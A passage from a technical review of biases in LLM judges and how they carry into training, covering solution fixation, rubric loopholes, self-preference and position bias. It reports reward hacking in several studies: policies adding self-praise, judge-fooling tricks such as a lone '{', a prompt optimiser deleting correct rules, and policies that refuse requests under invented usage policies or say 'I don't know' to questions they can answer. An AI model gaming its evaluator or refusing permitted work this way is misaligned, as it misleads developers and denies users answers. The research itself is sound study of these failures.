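The basic part has 1,056 questions in 12 areas, including code, translation and open questions. Each comes with a better and a worse answer from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer to each question, and GPT-4o-mini edited the worse answer to resemble it. For open questions, GPT-4o-mini could make at most three changes, such as replacing a few terms with ones from the reference or copying its opening phrase, and had to leave the facts and reasoning unchanged. Six judges then scored each answer separately, and scores within 0.5 points of each other counted as a tie.

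The advanced part has 400 harder samples with one answer each, which DeepSeek-R1 edited. The test of solution fixation took a different form in each subject:

- In mathematics, the editor rewrote flawed solutions to olympiad problems using the method of the official solution, with instructions to keep every error in its original step. An edit succeeded if a judge that had located the error no longer did.
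- In creative writing, the editor added plot events from the reference story. An edit succeeded if the score rose by at least 0.5 points.
- In role-play, the editor added two to four events from the original dialogue. An edit succeeded if the score rose by at least 10 points, on a different scale.

### Results on the basic set

The table shows how often each judge scored the better answer higher, in percent, first without the reference and then with it.

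| Judge | Ordinary answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 → 70.6 | 56.7 → 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 → 69.8 | 60.9 → 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 74.0 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 → 76.3 | 64.9 → 63.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6 → 72.6 | 62.1 → 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 72.9 | 64.3 → 59.8 |

The reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.74 points on ordinary answers and lowered it by 1.66 points on edited ones. All six judges showed this pattern, but most of the losses were tiny. If a reference changes one verdict in ten, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 2 points on a set of this size. Only DeepSeek-R1's loss of 4.5 points was clearly larger than that.

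Comparing ordinary with edited answers is more informative. Editing lowered the judges' accuracy by an average of 8.3 points when they saw no reference and by 12.8 points when they did. About two-thirds of the drop therefore occurred without a reference. Small models had written many of the original answers, so making a weak one more like DeepSeek-V3's may simply have improved it. The other 4.5 points are a better estimate of how much more judges favor answers that resemble a reference when they can see it. This increase was largest for DeepSeek-V3 (6.4 points), the judge whose own answers served as references.

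Even 4.5 points is probably too high for an ordinary mix of tasks, because Li and colleagues first tried their edits on 40 questions from each area, then took most of the final set from the areas where accuracy changed most. The four least affected areas contributed only four questions each.

### Results on the advanced set

The edits worked much more often on the harder tasks. In mathematics, they succeeded on 47% of samples with QwQ-32B and 36% with DeepSeek-R1, and in role-play on 45% and 43%. The table shows the results for creative writing. The rate for unedited answers is presumably how often a score rises this much by chance when a judge rescores the same story.

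| Judge | Edited stories (%) | Unedited stories (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 52 | 19 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 7 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 8 | 45 |

For unedited mathematics answers, the rates were 11% for QwQ-32B and 8% for DeepSeek-R1, so chance explains only a small part of these results too.

### Are reasoning models more vulnerable?

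QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Li and colleagues compared them with two related general models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that reasoning makes judges more vulnerable. On the edited answers in the basic set, adding a reference or a rubric lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance by an average of 3.35 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 1.27. QwQ-32B lost about 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-32B about 0.5.

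The differences behind these ratios are only one or two points. DeepSeek-R1 was still slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 when both judged edited answers with a reference. In creative writing, the reasoning models' lead shrinks to 8 points for one pair and 3 for the other after subtracting the rates for unedited stories. With 200 stories, gaps of that size could be due to chance. This evidence does not establish the claim, though it may be true.

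The proposed explanation is that a model that reasons at length compares the answer with the reference point by point. Li and colleagues give an example in which a judge assesses a dialogue between Katniss and President Snow, characters from *The Hunger Games*. Katniss is almost silent in the original, and the judge marks the new version down because she asks questions, even though the prompt had warned that the reference might contain errors. This shows what fixation could look like, but we can't tell from a single case how common it is.

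### Do these tests show judges rejecting valid answers?

In ComplexEval, Li and colleagues define solution fixation mainly as penalising valid solutions that differ from the reference, but they never have a judge grade a solution known to be both valid and different. Their tests move an answer towards the reference and check whether the judge treats it more favourably. A judge could favour answers that resemble the reference and still give the semicircle proof full marks.

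In mathematics, every answer in the test contains an error, so a successful edit means that the judge became too lenient. That is a real problem, but it is the opposite of rejecting a correct proof. The result also depends on how well DeepSeek-R1 preserved the errors, because it is hard to rewrite a proof with a different method and keep each mistake in the same step. If DeepSeek-R1 accidentally repaired or moved an error, the judge was right not to find it in the original step.

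The story edits may have made the stories better. In one example, an unnamed traveller visits a design studio and leaves inspired. The edited version turns the traveller into a troubled woman with a blank journal, who fills it as she decides what to change in her life. QwQ-32B gave the original 5.19 and the edited version 6.81. Li and colleagues argue that the additions spoil the story's subtlety, but some readers would prefer the version in which more happens. Scoring both versions without a reference would help to settle this. The basic set included that control, and most of the effect remained there.

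A simpler explanation for the role-play result is that the rubric counts it as a flaw when characters react differently than in the original dialogue. A judge that scores closer matches higher is following its instructions, so the developer who wrote the rubric is responsible for at least part of the fixation.

### What happens to correct answers in an exam

The closest thing to a direct test is a physics study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions with and without the correct solution. Three people had also marked these answers.

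Giving the models the solution reduced the error in their average mark from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. It hardly made them harsher on correct answers. On the 652 answers to which people gave full marks, the models took off 7.9% of the marks without the solution and 8.4% with it.

Yeadon and colleagues also looked at cases where all five models disagreed completely with the human markers. When the models had the solution, the number of worthless answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one case, the models marked too strictly, rejecting 9.361 yards for a difference in length that the textbook gave as 9.4. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the solution acts as a stricter template, which would be a form of solution fixation.

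An increase of three cases is too small to show that a reference answer makes a judge reject other correct solutions. When the researchers added the solution to the prompt, they also told the models to be strict. A fair comparison would have used the same instruction with and without the solution.

The study probably can't detect fixation on a method. Most questions are worth only one or two marks, which leaves little room for a different approach. The human markers also saw the reference answer, so they may have rejected some valid alternatives themselves.

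Proofs leave more room for different methods. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a judge that had a reference solution or marking scheme with one that had neither. On strong proofs, worth 5 to 7 points, the first judge gave 0.8 points more on average. This suggests that references don't generally make judges reject good proofs.

That average could still hide losses on a few unusual proofs. One proof used a valid approach with coordinates but mislabelled a point, and the judge treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified. Fixation may have contributed to this harsh verdict, but the wrong label is enough to explain it.

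### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use problems that people can solve by two different methods, A and B. Experts would first confirm that a solution by each method is correct and complete. The judge would then grade each solution twice, once against a reference that uses method A and once against a reference that uses method B. Let s(A|B) be the score of the method A solution when the reference uses method B. Solution fixation is then

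F = ½ [s(A|A) − s(A|B) + s(B|B) − s(B|A)]

Suppose the two solutions score 6.8 and 6.6 out of 7 against their matching references, and 6.1 and 5.7 against each other's. Then F = ½ (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.8 points. Differences in quality between the solutions cancel because the formula compares each solution only with itself. If one reference makes the judge stricter with every solution, that effect cancels too.

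The judge should also grade both solutions with no reference. This would show whether the reference lowers the score of the solution with a different method or raises the score of the matching one. The test also needs flawed solutions by both methods, because a judge that accepts everything would show no fixation under this formula. Repeating each prompt, as with planted cues, would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

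No published study seems to have run this test, and none seems to have repeated ComplexEval on the leading judges of 2026. *RefGrader* (2025) describes a multi-step grading procedure that uses a set of reference solutions and performs substantially better than a single prompt. This hints that one reference may be too narrow, but the procedure changes more than the number of references, so the improvement could have another cause.

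### The risk of judging without a reference

Removing the reference would prevent solution fixation, but it would often make the judge worse. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared judges with human experts. They found that, without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Their data include 160 questions written by finance professionals, one of which asks for a comparison of three methods that companies use to report their ownership of other companies.

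A high overall agreement rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions, and agrees with the experts on 95% of those but only 60% of the other 20. Its overall agreement is still 88%. The problem is worst when developers compare the strongest models, because the questions that separate those models are likely to be difficult for the judge too.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. The quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. With high-quality references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

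Models also need help grading proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade 48 flawed solutions from a US mathematics olympiad. They measured agreement with expert grades by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Without a reference or marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53, compared with 0.76 between two experts.

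Adding both raised the models' agreement by an average of 0.06. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution. The average gain may also be inflated, because Ospanov and colleagues made the flawed solutions by inserting errors into the reference solutions, so a judge could find many of the errors by comparing the two. This set also can't be used to test whether a judge rejects correct solutions that use other methods.

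A judge without a reference is especially likely to overrate weak work. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the judge with no additional material scored poor proofs 1.7 points too high on average. Of the 20 largest disagreements between the judges with and without this material, 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

### What judges do with a wrong reference

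A false reference can make a judge reject correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues also gave their five models false solutions, for example with the sign reversed or the main number doubled. The error in the average mark was 31.6%, compared with 12.7% when the models had no solution. Five fully correct answers, each worth several marks, received zero from all five models. However, the prompt told the models to compare the answer with the solution, so they were partly following instructions.

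Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite fault, in which judges disregard the reference. They replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told the judges to treat any answer that matched the reference as correct. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy under this rule fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. The judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference because those answers contradicted what the models had learned. GPT-5 mostly followed the rule, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

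The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of error. A false fact contradicts the judge's existing knowledge, but detecting a doubled number requires redoing the calculation. The studies also use opposite standards, since following a false reference counts as a failure in the physics test and a success in the factual one. Developers therefore need to decide whether the judge should check the reference or apply it as given, and say so in the prompt.

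### Other biases from references and rubrics

Li and colleagues describe two more biases that come from references or similar background material. Format bias is a preference for answers with the same structure and wording as the reference, such as "let x be" in a proof. In mathematics, edits that imitated the reference in this way succeeded on 27 to 55% of samples, compared with 8 to 27% for unedited answers. Stereotype amplification occurs when background material strengthens a judge's stereotypes. The evidence for this bias is weak, although the researchers call it strong. Edits that made characters behave in a stereotyped way that did not suit the scene succeeded only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than no edit.

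The remaining two biases come from rubrics. Criteria loophole bias means that a judge overlooks faults the rubric doesn't mention. In creative writing, edits that exploited such gaps succeeded 8 to 12 points more often than making no edit. Criteria entanglement bias is a halo effect, in which a good score on one criterion raises the scores on others. Here the difference was 14 to 26 points, although part of it may be a deserved gain on the criterion that the edit improved.

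Long rubrics can also have more criteria than a judge can track. When Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 faults, the judges listed no more than about 15. Checking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found severe entanglement between judging criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The scores on most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93. Some correlation is natural because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but a more complete answer is usually less concise, so a judge that assessed each criterion separately should often score these two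 differently. Scores this closely correlated give a developer little more information than a single score would, whether in a benchmark or as a training reward.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the five scores. A regression on these scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-32B was 71% with its reasoning turned on. Some of this unexplained variation may not be a fault, because the prompt let the judge weigh the criteria differently for each question, while the regression used the same weights throughout. Still, reading the rubric would give someone little idea of how DeepSeek-R1-32B reaches its verdicts. The published ranking hides this problem because, after the benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the five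 criteria appear to explain almost all of the differences between models.

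## What does a biased judge teach a model trained on its scores?

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when features that the judge wrongly rewards raise the score without the improvement in quality that developers want. A bias that changes few verdicts in a benchmark can do more harm in training, because training compares huge numbers of answers and the bias pushes the model in the same direction each time. But the model can learn a bias only if its answers to the same question already vary in the feature the judge favours.

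### How selection builds up bias

A judge's score s for an answer has three parts:

s = q + b + e

Here q is the answer's true quality, b is the judge's bias for or against the answer's features, and e is random noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same breakdown.

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, the bias is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 0.5, both follow a normal distribution, and there is no noise. The standard deviation of the score is

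√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118

The highest of 16 normally distributed values averages 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept answer scores about 1.118 × 1.766 ≈ 1.97 points above the average answer. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores (1/1.25) and therefore for 80% of this gain, or 1.58 points. The other 0.39 points come from bias. An unbiased judge would have picked an answer 1.77 points better than average, so the bias lowers the kept answer's quality by 0.19 points.

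Bias accounts for a larger share of the gain in score from selection as the policy improves. Suppose that after some training the standard deviation of answer quality falls to 0.5, while the bias varies as much as before. Selection then adds 0.62 points each of quality and bias. This may help explain why reward hacking often appears after a period of real improvement.

Quality still rises in both examples. Selection lowers quality only if the features the judge likes make answers worse and the bias varies more than quality does. Noise makes selection less accurate, but it favours no particular feature, so the policy learns nothing consistent from it.

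### What cancels in a group comparison

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to one prompt and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for the weight of answer i, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

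Subtracting the group's mean score removes any bias that is the same for every answer in the group. The table shows four answers and how far each score is from the mean, before that distance is divided by the standard deviation.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| No bias | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Judge adds 2 points to every answer | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
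| Judge adds 2 points to answer 1 only | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In the last row, training encourages the worst answer as much as the best and discourages the two in between.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bias. Suppose a judge gives seven of eight answers a 6 and gives the eighth 6.1 because of its bold headings. The eighth answer's advantage is about 2.5, the same as if the judge had given it a 9. Real scores usually vary for other reasons too, so a difference of 0.1 would matter little. As with position bias, then, a judge's preference has the most effect when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

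### How each bias should act

These two examples suggest how the four biases should affect training. What follows is reasoning, and the experiments come afterwards.

If the developer's instruction to the judge includes a claim about what most people prefer, that claim is the same for every answer the judge scores, so most of its effect should cancel out. Such a claim matters if the policy can write it into its answers, for instance as "most experts agree that", but training can reinforce these claims only after the policy starts making them.

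In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using judges that sometimes accept tricks such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned a trick in 12 of 36 runs. The first trick it learned had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

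The original policy produced these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to add them to earlier training data. A policy that almost never claims that most people support its answer is unlikely to learn to do so, even from a judge that would reward it. Judges from 2026 also react little to such claims, and some judges of code are less likely to choose an answer described as popular, which would teach a policy to avoid making these claims.

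A model trained with a judge that rewards attractive formatting should quickly learn to add more of it, because most models already use headings, lists and bold type, and adding more takes no knowledge of the subject. The model should also quickly learn to avoid features that the judge penalises. If the judge marks down citations, for example, the model could learn to leave out useful ones as well as invented ones.

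Self-preference should pull the policy towards the judge's style. One policy writes all the answers in a group, so a fixed bonus for the policy's model family cancels when the answers are compared. But the judge still scores answers higher when they are more like its own writing.

**Solution fixation.** The reference answer is the same for the whole group, but some answers resemble it more than others. Suppose a policy writes eight correct proofs, and the judge gives 7 points to each of the six that use the reference method and 6 points to each of the two that use another. The advantages are +0.54 for the reference method and −1.62 for the other. Training then makes the other method rarer, even though its proofs are correct, and the policy tries fewer approaches. A judge that also overrates flawed answers resembling the reference, as in ComplexEval, would reward imitation too.

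### Training with a planted bias

Wang and colleagues built a judge with a known bias so that they could measure reward hacking precisely. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer by a rubric. Another checked for a single feature, and answers that had it earned a bonus of 0.5. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a specific output structure.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The table shows when this began and how the policy then performed on a benchmark for its task.

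| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Output structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

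Training without the bonus raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for medicine. All six hacked policies scored below these results, and four scored below the untrained model.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were about half the odds in an unsuccessful one. Policies generally learned a feature sooner when it appeared more often in successful answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. That pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

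These results give little support to the prediction that policies learn formatting quickly. The output structure took 301 steps to catch on in one task, then spread slowly, and it never caught on in the other. But this structure was hard to produce. Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time when the researchers simply asked for it, compared with 95 to 100% for the other features. Headings and bold type are probably much easier to produce.

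These runs provide little evidence of how soon a natural bias would take effect. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any answer with a rubric score above 0.5 as successful. They do show that a benchmark with an LLM judge can miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise while training on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus.

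### Training with a judge's own errors

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that judges made on their own, without planting any. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checking each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

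With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On the separate HealthBench benchmark, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The selection example predicts part of the rise. Once the policy meets the easier criteria, fewer real improvements remain, so false credits make up a larger share of new credits. A typical false credit went to an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

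A more accurate judge could not make up for a weak rubric. Leading models rated the trained policy's answers above the untrained model's when they graded with the rubric, but below them when they graded without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The policy had learned to exploit the criteria loophole bias described in the previous section.

### What carries over to new questions

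*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined what a model learns from its judge beyond the training questions. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model trained on its scores mostly memorised that answer for that one question. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the model trained on their scores 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

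The judge's doubts about a whole category of questions carried over almost completely to the model trained on its scores. Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained, correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" for the Roman Republic a 96% probability of being correct, but the threshold for acceptance was about 98%. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could previously answer, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It could still answer most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

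To establish the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and did not change the rest of the 750 training questions. In the more lenient version of this test, Llama refused 5% of the questions about unseen capitals after training with all 12 answers accepted, and 90% after training with all 12 rejected.

Using the majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. The two policies still refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could previously name. The judges often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. A jury's vote can still be a useful reward when its members make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a small model to match the consensus of other models raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 4.5 points, compared with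 5.5 for training on the true answers.

Rewarding long answers also made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Formatting should carry over to new questions too, because the trained model can add it to any answer.

The lost capitals suggest a similar risk from solution fixation. If a judge rejects a few proofs that use coordinates, the policy might stop using coordinates altogether. But the comparison is loose, because saying "I don't know" is far easier than switching to another method, and Yue and Vance did not test long answers.

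Random errors do much less harm at moderate rates. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers during training lowered a policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.4% to 47.8%. Wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect answers lowered it to 46.8%.

### Does a stronger judge prevent reward hacking?

More accurate judges are harder to exploit, but they can still be exploited. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw no reference answer, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The table shows the seven combinations for the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

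AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the share it rejected at first. If a judge first accepts 20% of wrong answers and later 60%, the fraction is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. The last two columns compare solutions to new problems before and after 150 training steps.

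| Judge | AUC | Fooled fraction | Judge accepts (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |

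Every judge accepted more solutions after training, but the policy solved no more problems. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is larger because the combinations share judges and policies.

For comparison with the last column, a control run rewarded the same policy for true correctness, and it still solved only 32% of the problems after 150 steps. The flat result with Qwen2.5-7B is therefore no evidence against that judge, but the weaker judges' rewards did cause the steep falls. Rewarding true correctness raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised it by more than 3.7 points on average at any stage.

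The wrong solutions looked ordinary. In one, the larger policy had to add up the pictures that three people drew. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the answer. The judge made this mistake because of limited ability, and none of the four biases is needed to explain it.

Wang could not determine whether the speed of reward hacking depends more on the judge's accuracy or on its lead over the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests a judge that is weaker than its policy. A policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class soon learned to exploit its judge, the smaller Flash Lite model, and weakening the judge sped this up.

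With a stronger judge, hacking can also be harder to notice. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that only give a score, and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to evaluate the policies trained with each. The larger model's scores soon fell for policies trained with the non-reasoning judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well, partly because they had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbids it and declare the refusal appropriate. One such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the default judge, so a developer who checked the training only with a second judge would have thought it had succeeded.

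### When a model rewrites prompts for a higher score

Selection can exploit a judge without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for contract review and code assessment in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and software keeps the version that scores best.

In one case, the judge compared a model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave certain keywords a lot of weight. The rewritten prompt told the model to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding faulty clauses. The exact size of this jump is doubtful because the two rates must cover different sets of cases. The test sets used to score explanations have at most 19 cases, so 23.1% must mean 3 of 13, and no whole number of passes out of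 13 gives 80%.

Another case resembles solution fixation. A model and a human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement as a problem. The model's reason was that the contractor could not control the revenue, while the reviewer's was that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because the explanation lacked an expected phrase. Selecting prompts by this judge's scores would favour a prompt that supplies the phrase over one that improves the reasoning.

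Wahi's other cases show that the judge is not always to blame:

- A rewrite replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.
- A data error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, because following them lowered the score.

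These are one engineer's reports of single runs on small test sets, so they cannot show how common such failures are. But the failures occurred in real use, whereas most of the training experiments used small models and artificial conditions.

### Which of the four biases have researchers followed through training?

Of the four biases, researchers have traced only beauty bias from a judge's natural preference to a trained model's output, and only in images. Image generators trained on preference models' scores produced more attractive faces, as an earlier section describes. For text, the closest experiment is the one that planted a bonus for an output structure, which had little to do with beauty.

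Nobody seems to have tested whether a policy trained with a judge that follows claimed majorities starts to invent majorities. The tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied include unsupported claims that an answer is correct, but not claims about what most people think.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to answering this question for self-preference. The researchers gave a favourite animal to a judge built on the same base model as the policy, for example by telling it that it loves elephants. The policy wrote only lists of numbers or invented syllables, which the judge scored. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the policy's own preference shifted measurably towards the judge's animal, compared with a policy whose judge liked a different animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers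 detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

The result shows that a judge's scores can pass on a preference that is not visible in the text, at least between closely related models. It does not show that the judge overrates the policy's answers or that the policy adopts the judge's style. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises that concern about a Qwen policy trained with a Qwen judge, and proposes also scoring the finished policy with a judge from another family.

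One such check found no sign of the problem. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a rewritten prompt raised a research agent's score by 0.069 according to judges from the agent's own model family and by 0.129 according to Claude Opus 4.8. The check covered only 12 tasks and changed only the prompt, so it cannot rule out an effect in longer training.

No experiment has followed solution fixation through training either. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) provides some evidence that references don't narrow what a policy writes. A policy trained to match features of reference answers gave answers that overlapped with one another about as much as the original model's did (24.0 versus 23.7, where higher means more similar). But fixed rules calculated the reward, not a judge, and the measure compares wording, so it could miss a policy that varied its wording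 but solved every problem by the same method.

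## Which corrections reduce the biases?

Showing a judge the two answers in both orders removes position bias, and extra training can make a judge much less sensitive to particular cues. No known correction removes every bias, and some reduce one bias but strengthen another. Developers can change the prompt, add judges, adjust the verdicts afterwards or retrain the judge.

### Judging both orders

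The simplest correction is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time, and average the two verdicts. Each answer comes first once, so the order gives neither an overall advantage. This requires one extra call per pair.

Features that belong to an answer do not cancel. Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by 0.5 points, the judge gives Y an undeserved 0.8 for its markdown, and whichever answer comes first gains 0.6. X's lead is then

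- 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.3 when X comes first, so X wins;
- 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.9 when Y comes first, so Y wins;
- −0.3 on average, so Y wins.

The 0.6 cancels out, but the bonus for markdown remains, so the worse answer wins. An answer's length, tone, citations and authorship are also the same in either position, so the biases they cause remain too. The effect of a claimed majority also remains if the claim backs the same answer both times.

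### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt, on five models from 2024 and 2025. Position bias was at most 0.04, while the preference for markdown ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on the same scale. Correcting for position bias, the most common remedy, therefore targets one of the smallest biases. But the position test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. On ordinary pairs, many verdicts still changed when the order of the answers was reversed. Recording those disagreements as ties raised the share of ties by about 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 for GPT-4o.

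The table shows how many percentage points each strategy added to a judge's agreement with the correct label. MT-Bench has ordinary questions with human votes, and LLMBar has misleading pairs of answers in which one is clearly better. In "Reasoning", the judge analyzes the answers step by step before giving a verdict. "Combined" adds a rubric to the reasoning and presents the answers in both orders.

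| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.3 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
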